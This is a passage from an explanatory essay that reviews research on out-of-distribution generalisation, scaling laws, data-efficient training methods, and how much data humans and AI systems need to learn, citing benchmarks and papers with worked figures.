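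The EsoLang-Bench website earlier reported that the best agent scored 13.8% on Brainfuck and that agents with tools still performed far below their level in mainstream languages. GPT-5.4 now averages 99.7% across four of the benchmark's languages, and three agents solved every Whitespace problem. The original scores of 0% to 11% therefore no longer describe what frontier systems can do with tools.

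It is less clear what the new scores imply about OOD generalisation, because an agent that writes a generator turns most of an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This is a legitimate way to cope with novelty, and human programmers do it when they write a compiler, but it requires a familiar language that can be used to produce code in the unfamiliar one. When the researchers ruled out generators, the two strongest agents solved 27 and 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. This is far better than 5, so practice with an interpreter helps a great deal by itself, but it is still far below their results in Python.

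Rarity also can't explain the whole gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 100% of the problems in Whitespace, which has 125 projects on GitHub, but only 15% in Brainfuck, the best represented of the five languages there. Public code exists in all five, so none is outside the support of the training data. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are awkward by design, so the test combines rare inputs with a difficult notation.

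SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, uses real bug reports from well-known Python projects. Comparing agents may be more informative than looking at their absolute scores.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Average over four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest setting) | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
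| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

Six agents score within seven points of each other on the familiar Python projects, but their scores on the esoteric problems span 88 points. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beats GPT-5.4 mini on the Python projects but solves about a third as many esoteric problems. The close relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy seen in image classifiers does not hold between these two tests.

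Sharma and colleagues also tested what the weaker agents lacked. Written advice to build a generator hardly helped. A small library of working Python functions, which contained no solutions to any of the problems, raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Haiku 4.5. So two of the three agents could use the strategy when they were given the functions, but could not write the functions themselves.

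### Longer puzzles

A tester can also keep the rules of a task fixed and make it longer. Shojaee and colleagues did this with four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacked blocks.

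Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models from early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at about eight. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

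Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden change in reasoning, because a longer answer has more chances for error. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it completes M moves without an error is p^M.

| Disks | Moves | Complete solutions if p = 99% | Complete solutions if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
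| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since knowing the next move does not prevent copying errors. But it doesn't explain why Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with ten disks, yet went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. Nor does it explain why Claude made valid moves only up to the fourth in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

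One of the two objections critics raised to the design concerns limits on output length. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) assumes about 10 tokens per move. If a model repeats the whole list of moves at every step, a solution of M moves takes roughly 5M² tokens. Seven disks would then need about 80,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available to Claude and DeepSeek-R1. But if the model writes the list only once, eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and even twelve fit. The limit therefore makes failures at thirteen or more disks uninformative, but it explains the collapse at eight only if the models kept repeating the list.

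The other objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three people. This serious design flaw invalidates the results for those puzzles, but it doesn't affect the puzzle with three pairs, which has a solution and which Claude failed.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed because they met too few examples in training, since the web contains many solutions to the Tower of Hanoi but probably few to larger versions of River Crossing. If so, the number of moves is a poor measure of how far a puzzle is from the training data, and the comparison between the two puzzles reflects how well the training data covers each one.

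The study and both replies date from mid-2025, so they can't show whether the models of late 2026 still collapse. The work on esoteric languages suggests that the answer now depends on the test conditions. An agent that can run code would probably write a short program to print the moves, so its accuracy would hardly depend on the number of disks. Newer models may well be able to carry out hundreds of moves without a tool, too.

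### Does reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks?

Developers train reasoning models with RLVR, mostly on mathematics and code. If the resulting skill extended to tasks outside this training, that would be a significant advance.

Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, gives one reason for doubt. Suppose RLVR raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%. That is a large gain at pass@1, but the original model already had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 50 attempts, so in this case the training made an existing ability more reliable rather than adding a new one. Yue and colleagues (2025), discussed by Shojaee and colleagues, found that models with and without RLVR reach the same pass@k when k is large enough.

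Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary language models did about as well as reasoning models on MATH-500, a familiar benchmark, when both kinds were given equal numbers of tokens. The ordinary models used theirs to make more attempts at each problem. On puzzles of medium difficulty, however, DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly outperformed their ordinary counterparts, even though the ordinary models had more attempts. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and on hard ones both kinds failed.

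The advantage was larger on the puzzles than on standard mathematics problems, which is evidence for some transfer. This evidence is not conclusive, because the developers have not published their training tasks, which may have included similar puzzles. The advantage also disappeared as the puzzles got larger, so any transfer delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

Many tasks have no answer key, so training needs another source of reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) studies methods that take the reward from the model itself. In majority voting, for example, the model answers a question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. This pushes the model towards its most common answer, which can be correct even when only 40% of the answers are. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model more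 confident in its mistake.

He and colleagues show that all rewards of this kind sharpen the preferences the model started with. In their experiments, performance rose at first and later collapsed, and the timing depended more on the original model than on the details of the method. Performance did not collapse when the training set was small. The results concern only rewards without known answers, so they do not show that ordinary RLVR is limited in the same way. But they suggest that a model is unlikely to extend its abilities to a new field just by agreeing with itself. Gains lasted longer when the reward came from checking a solution, in tasks where checking is easier than solving, though He and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

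## How much data language models need, and what reduces it

Skalse's objection to the scaling argument concerns how much data a language model needs to reach a given level of performance. For pretraining, developers estimate this with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that treats 50,000 tokens as equally likely has a loss of 10.8.

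### The Chinchilla formula

Most later work builds on the scaling law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

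The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model the researchers built to test their results. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on a large set of exam questions. Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same amount of computation but with four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data, scored 60.0%.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla itself, these give a parameter term of 0.081, a data term of 0.075 and a total loss of about 1.97. Both terms are power laws, like the lookup table's error, so returns diminish quickly. Halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much data.

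### What an infinitely large model would save

Larger models reach a given loss with less data, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this saving is limited. If the original model made the best use of its computation, he says, even an infinite number of parameters would cut the data needed for the same loss by a factor of only about 10.

The calculation is short. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. That lowers the parameter term by α per cent and raises the data term by β per cent. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

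α × parameter term = β × data term.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus. With the exponents in the 2022 paper, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term. Infinite parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. It is proportional to D^−0.28, so D could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. In general, the saving is

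(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The exponents vary between studies. Two later papers on repeated text made new fits. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used data points from the 2022 paper and assumed equal exponents. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) used its own training runs.

| Fit | α | β | Most that extra parameters can save |
|---|---|---|---|
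| Original paper | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. The algebra supports this, because the saving can't exceed e^(1/α) whatever β is. That limit is 19 for α = 0.34. A thousandfold saving would require α below 0.145, about half the lowest value in the table.

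The saving depends more on the starting point. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the best split between parameters and data, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens, the corrected formula implies that a model with infinitely many parameters would reach the same loss with about 170 times less data. But most of that saving comes from moving to a moderately larger model. A model with 30 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 570 billion tokens, which is 24 times less data, and increasing the parameters from there to infinity would save only a further factor of 7.

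A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes one formula, fitted to models that passed over their data once, holds far outside the range of those experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the runs that used less computation, it predicts those that used more less accurately as the gap grows. An infinite model trained on a finite text is the most extreme extrapolation possible, and such a model could simply memorise the text.

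### Overfitting and repeated text

In the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters always helps, and a token that the model meets for the tenth time counts as much as a new one. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, changed both features. Their formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ.

D now counts only distinct examples, while T counts every example processed, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which is 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The three parts of h represent too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. When h is small and the model processes each example once, the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's.

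This formula gives a very different answer for infinite parameters. If N grows without limit while D and T stay fixed, the overfitting term does too, and the loss rises to L₀. An infinitely large model would then be useless rather than data-efficient, and every amount of data would have a best model size. With 60,000 images of handwritten digits, for example, Bryant and Liu found the lowest error at about 250,000 parameters. They also tested how well six formulas predicted the results of larger runs from smaller ones, using four experiments of their own and five published studies of language models. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons.

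The constants depend on how the developer trains the model, though, so the overfitting term isn't a fixed property of neural networks. One way to reduce overfitting is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured its effect on repeated text. The simplest version of their formula counts repeated tokens as fresh but adds a penalty of

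P × R × N/U,

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of extra passes over them. Raising weight decay from its standard setting of 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%.

The penalty also changes how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and passes over the text. For 500 million distinct tokens and one compute budget, the Chinchilla formula recommended a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes. The fullest version of Lovelace and colleagues' formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they trained both models, the larger had a loss of 2.88 and the smaller 3.02.

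Qin and colleagues asked how much fresh text a repeated text is worth. In their model, r extra passes over D tokens are worth

D × R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

fresh tokens. The first extra pass is worth almost as much as new text if R* is large, and no number of passes is worth more than R* times the original text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* had treated this ceiling as a constant. Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and found that it falls as the model grows and as the number of tokens per parameter rises. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted values give a ceiling of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, and 1.5 for one with 7 billion.

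They also had a small language model rewrite each document in up to 16 ways, for instance as a list of questions and answers. This helped small models more than plain repetition did, but their formula predicts that it stops helping at 7 billion parameters or more. If these trends continue, repeating or rewriting text reduces the need for new text least for the largest models, which need the most data. This conclusion extrapolates to models over ten times as large as any they trained, and it applies only to these two methods.

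### Spending computation instead of data

Kim and colleagues imagined a developer with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. They first tuned the model size and number of passes over the text in a standard training recipe, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75. More passes eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

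Then they tuned weight decay as well. For the two largest models, the best value was 3.2, over 30 times the usual 0.1. The loss now kept falling as the models grew, closely following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. So the rise that Bryant and Liu's formula predicts did not appear in this range when the researchers adjusted weight decay to each model size.

Their other method was ensembling, or training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. One theory is that a text often contains several features that each predict the next token, and that a single network tends to learn only some of them, while separately trained networks learn different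 ones.

To express these gains in terms of data, the researchers estimated how many tokens the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss and divided that number by 200 million.

| Recipe with tuned weight decay | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times | trained |
| One model, infinitely large | 2.29 times | extrapolated |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | trained |
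| Infinitely many models, infinitely large | 5.17 times | extrapolated |

The headline figure of 5.17 therefore describes a system that nobody can build, while the 3.75 comes from models that exist. The saving of 2.29 times for an infinitely large model is not comparable with the 8.5 times calculated earlier, because the standard models here already had part of the possible saving. They were much larger than the Chinchilla split would suggest and made several passes over the data.

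Running many models takes a lot of compute, but a single small model can keep much of the gain. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of the generated text and the original text. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size. Even text generated by a single model helped train a better model of the same size, provided the real text stayed in the mixture.

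They repeated the main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. As data grew, the loss of every recipe fell at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. This would mean that the new methods reduce the data needed by a constant factor at any scale. A developer who wants a much lower loss would still face the same steep growth in data.

The researchers found a larger saving in a test on mathematics. They further trained a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight versions of it averaged 40.6% on three sets of problems. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens with an earlier study's settings scored 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of it comes from better settings. With 4 billion tokens, reducing the batch size (the amount of text per training step) raised a single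 model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

The company Q Labs turned the problem into an open competition. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026) reported that an ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, reached a loss that a standard model would need a billion tokens to match. The models also pass their signal through some layers several times, which adds computation per token without adding parameters.

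In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the saving from 10 to 12.9 times. The method saves a copy of the model after every second pass over the text and trains each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. At the end it averages the copies, giving more weight to those that add most to the group.

The size of the saving depends on the reference, a simpler series of models trained on different amounts of text:

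| System | Distinct tokens | Loss | Tokens the reference needs for this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 million | 4.73 | 100 million |
| Q Labs' network, one ordinary pass | 100 million | 3.80 | about 230 million |
| Q Labs' network, four ordinary passes | 100 million | 3.37 | about 400 million |
| Ensemble of eight models | 100 million | 3.05 | about 1 billion |
| Best *q0* ensemble | 100 million | 2.99 | about 1.29 billion |

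Training Q Labs' network with four ordinary passes over the data already reduces the data needed by a factor of 4, so the more unusual methods account for roughly another factor of 3. They also require a lot of computation. The best ensemble took 960 passes, or 96 billion processed tokens, about 75 times as many as the 1.29 billion distinct tokens it replaced. This is worthwhile only for a developer who has run out of text but still has spare computing power.

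Nobody has shown that such savings hold at the scale of a frontier model. Olmo 3's pretraining text is almost 60,000 times as large as the Slowrun's. As the amount of data grows, Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that ensembling keeps its advantage, whereas Qin and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition shrinks. Both could be right, since an ensemble reduces errors that repetition does not.

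### How many examples a concept needs

An average loss can hide large differences between common and rare subjects, because rare subjects contribute little to it. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) examined these differences in models trained on captioned images, including CLIP models trained on 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. The researchers estimated how often each concept occurred in the training data and compared this with the models' performance on 17 image classification datasets and on tests of finding and generating images. The models received no further training for these tests.

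Performance on a concept improved linearly only as the number of its examples grew exponentially. If each tenfold increase added 10 percentage points, a concept with 1,000 examples and 40% accuracy would need a million examples to reach 70%. Doubling the whole dataset would add only about 3 points for each concept.

This makes "zero-shot" a misleading name for such tests. The models had no training examples from the test datasets, but their accuracy depended on how well the pretraining data covered each concept. This dependence also fits the earlier finding that CLIP's robustness came from its varied training images.

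Patel sees the same dependence in recent language models, and doubts that their training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years. Patel thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the data, and that each new professional skill takes example solutions and marking guides from at least hundreds of experts. Part of the evidence Patel gives is the number of very specific job advertisements from companies that supply such data, including one for people who convert old documents into polished Word files. Heavy spending on expert data suggests that the data helps, but doesn't show how much of it a model would need.

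Frequency does not explain everything in newer systems either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in the programming language Whitespace than in Brainfuck, which is more common. An agent that can run code and correct its errors may need fewer stored examples than a model that has to recognise a photograph at once.

### Does needing less data go with better OOD scores?

The data savings from ensembles, weight decay and repetition are all measured in-distribution, by loss on held-out text from the same source as the training text. A method could therefore reach a given loss with a tenth of the data without making the model any better on unfamiliar inputs.

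Needing fewer examples from P should bring some benefit, because the model has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of P. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "cat" happens to predict that the two sentences contradict each other. A model cannot learn this shortcut if the word never appears in its training data.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested the idea on 14 datasets and three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether a review is positive, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They trained each model on samples of different sizes from one dataset and tested it on that dataset and on others for the same task. They interpolated between the results to compare how many labelled examples two models needed to reach the same ID accuracy, and each model's robustness (its OOD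 accuracy) at that point.

They tried three ways to improve sample efficiency. The first was to phrase each example as a prompt in ordinary language, the second was to use a larger pretrained model, and the third was to pretrain on more text (10 million, 100 million or a billion tokens). Each improved sample efficiency wherever they tried it, though prompts did so only when there were few examples. The effect on average robustness was less consistent:

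| Change | Sentence pairs | Reviews | Finding answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | better with few examples | better with few examples | not tested |
| Larger model | almost no change | better | almost no change |
| More pretraining text | better | better | no significant change |

The benefit of prompts disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for sentence pairs and 130 for reviews. Models that used a prompt and no labelled examples were no more robust than expected from the trend for models trained on a few. This is evidence against the idea that avoiding P's examples is enough to make a model robust.

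Averages also hid differences between test sets. More pretraining text did not make models more robust on average at finding answers, but it did help on biomedical questions. Among models trained on single sentences from film reviews, larger ones did better on such sentences but no better on whole reviews, so they were less robust.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the models were small and old, and all the tasks involved understanding text rather than writing it. Liu and colleagues also counted only labelled examples. A model that needs a few thousand fewer labelled examples after pretraining on an extra 900 million tokens does not need less data overall.

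Mandal and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether a method that reduces pretraining data also improves accuracy at a given loss. Their ensemble of eight models, trained on 100 million tokens, had almost the same held-out loss as the reference trained on a billion. On three sets of science and common-sense questions, the ensemble averaged 64.4% and the reference 64.3%. The two *q0* ensembles scored 1.4 and 1.1 points higher than the reference at equal loss, but the standard error on each set of questions was about one point. Using a tenth of the data or less therefore brought little advantage beyond what the loss would predict. These questions are a mild test, however, because ordinary web text covers much of the same material.

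## Comparing the data needs of people and machines

In small experiments, the best ensembles needed about a thirteenth as much text as a standard language model. The gap between models and people appears to be much larger, since people learn to talk, read and reason from a tiny fraction of the words in a model's training data.

### How many words?

Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 200 million words by age 18. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel puts the difference at close to a millionfold.

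In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of words a person hears or reads by age 20. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, and reading two or three books a week adds some 10 million a year, for a total of around 400 million. A child who grows up with little language hears about 100,000 words a month, or roughly 30 million by age 20 without any reading. Frank notes that such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

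The table divides a model's training tokens by a person's words.

| Person | Olmo 3 (5.9 trillion tokens) | 20 trillion tokens | 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little speech, no reading (30 million words) | 200,000 | 670,000 | 6.7 million |
| Patel's estimate (200 million) | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Much speech and reading (400 million) | 15,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

Patel's millionfold therefore requires a training set at the top of the range. (Many tokens are only pieces of words, so counting both sides in words would lower every ratio by about a quarter.)

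These ratios compare how much data each learner received, not how much it needed to reach a given target. The essayist Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) that even a mediocre language model of 2024 had broader knowledge than any person alive. Some of the trillions of training tokens account for that breadth. If the target were next-word prediction, people would never reach the models' level.

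A fairer comparison is to give a model a human amount of text and see what it learns. In the BabyLM challenge, entrants train models on 10 million or 100 million words. In 2023, Frank judged that models trained on so little could at best produce incoherent continuations and could not learn in context. That now seems too harsh, since the Slowrun ensembles got most of their science and common-sense questions right. But they can still do much less than an adult can after 200 million words.

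### Driving and StarCraft

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, roughly 300,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, roughly 17 million times as far as the teenager.

The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move. Patel includes those years and still finds a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's mileage represents 330 million hours of driving, 3,600 times the teenager's total, which fits Patel's figure. Waymo's represents 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times the teenager's total, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Mileage is a rough guide to the amount of training data, because a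 company need not train on every mile it records.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games, which amount to 18 years of play at ten minutes each. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, after playing against versions of itself for about 13,300 years of game time, estimated from its training speed. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

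### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Patel disputes the suggestion that evolution has already pretrained a newborn's brain, arguing that the genome is too small to contain trained parameters. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes, but it can hold at most 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four letters. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even if the entire genome only set their strengths, it would have one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

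This rules out inheriting a trained network, but an inductive bias can be very short. For example, the instruction to use the same weights at every position fits on one line, and it would have fixed the network that copied binary numbers. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and loss functions for the brain. Frank mentions the theory that infants are born with some basic knowledge of objects, agents and events, perhaps through particular patterns of connections.

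An objective can also be compact enough to fit easily in a genome, and a reward for curiosity is one example. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes training programs on a small game that gave a reward only at the end. A program trained with a standard method was still far from finishing the game after 10 million steps. One with an extra reward for curiosity finished it in about 4 million.

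Evolution could account for a good part of the gap in data needs between people and machines without storing any parameters, but nobody has measured how much. People do not seem to inherit many finished skills. Gwern points out that some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a human baby can't crawl for the first 5,000 hours.

### What the senses add

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. With a small allowance for the second eye, a child receives about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by age 12. Forty trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, assuming four bits of information per token. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

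Patel's figure for all the senses is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A lower figure makes sense because most of what the eye sends is repetitive. In Gwern's example, a person who sits in a room staring at a screen receives very little new information. But even if a person receives only 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion would have had 200 times as much data as a person, instead of 100,000 times.

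The usual reply is that people who are blind from birth, and even deafblind people, are about as competent as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If the volume of data were what made people intelligent, losing 99% of it should impair them far more.

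This is a strong argument against the importance of data volume, but it doesn't show that words alone are enough. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and notices what happens, and may learn through touch much of what other children learn by sight. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because signing is language, and a child with fluent signers at home may receive plenty of it.

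Children also ask questions and choose what to explore, and adults simplify their speech for them. In theory, a learner who picks the right examples can learn from far fewer of them. Gwern doubts that this explains much of the difference between people and machines, since small children will watch the same video hundreds of times and tend to explore a new game almost at random.

### What players know before they start

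Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then redrew the game to hide different clues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
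|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All these clues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If slower players were more likely to quit, the 20-minute average understates the difficulty.

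The learning program could not manage this game, so the researchers compared it with people on a smaller one. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, or about 6,500 after the researchers replaced the pictures. The program needed about 4 million with either set of pictures, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original pictures and 600 times as many with the replacements.

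Hiding all the clues slowed people by a factor of 11 in the larger game. If it slowed them equally in the smaller one, they would need about 33,000 key presses, still 120 times fewer than the program. Some of the remaining gap also comes from prior knowledge, since the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they themselves found the game extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

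Hiding most of the clues made no significant difference to the program. However, it needed nearly twice as many steps when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. This was probably because its network applied the same filters everywhere in the picture, a built-in prior that is useful when things of the same kind look alike.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and the researchers hid rewards in the empty space around them. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

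### Learning one more skill

A pretrained model also has prior knowledge, so we can compare it with an educated adult when both meet something new. Models sometimes learn very quickly then, as GPT-5.4 did with Brainfuck. Gwern lists other comparisons in which networks seem to learn about as efficiently as people or animals, including one with chickens raised in virtual reality.

Patel replies that evolution can't explain why each added skill still takes hundreds of experts, because pretraining is over by then. The model also practises far more than a student, who might try a textbook problem once or twice. In reinforcement learning, it makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

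Patel adds that an educated person does not need 100 teachers to learn a new programming language, but a pretrained model does. The Brainfuck result is a counterexample, at least for an agent that can run code. GPT-5.4 did far worse when it had to write Brainfuck by hand. A model also loses a skill it picked up in context once the text leaves the prompt, unless someone saves notes or retrains the model, whereas a person who learns a language this way keeps much of it.

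It is also debatable whether the 500,000 attempts should count as data, since the model writes them itself, given only a task and a way to check the answer. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to generate synthetic data. The method works only if the model sometimes finds a correct solution, which is why developers first need so many examples from experts.

### Practice inside a predicted world

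A program can also practise without the real task if it first learns a world model, which predicts what its actions will do. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model with planning. At each step, the program predicts where several possible actions would lead and chooses the most promising. It also uses its latest world model to learn more from old experience.

The program had about two hours of play to learn each of the 26 Atari games it was tested on, with no pretraining. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the human score.

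| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Share of human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 743% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |

EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. Its average score was 243% and its median 129%, so a few very high scores raised the average. It mostly did well in games that need quick reactions and reward the player often. It barely beat random play in Private Eye, which requires long exploration with few rewards and where knowing what a detective is supposed to do probably helps. Still, a network with no prior knowledge can learn many simple games from two hours of play, so neural networks do not always need thousands of times more experience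 than people.

Minecraft is much harder. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find one from scratch without human examples. Every trained copy of it found diamonds within 100 million steps of play, or about 58 days at 20 steps a second.

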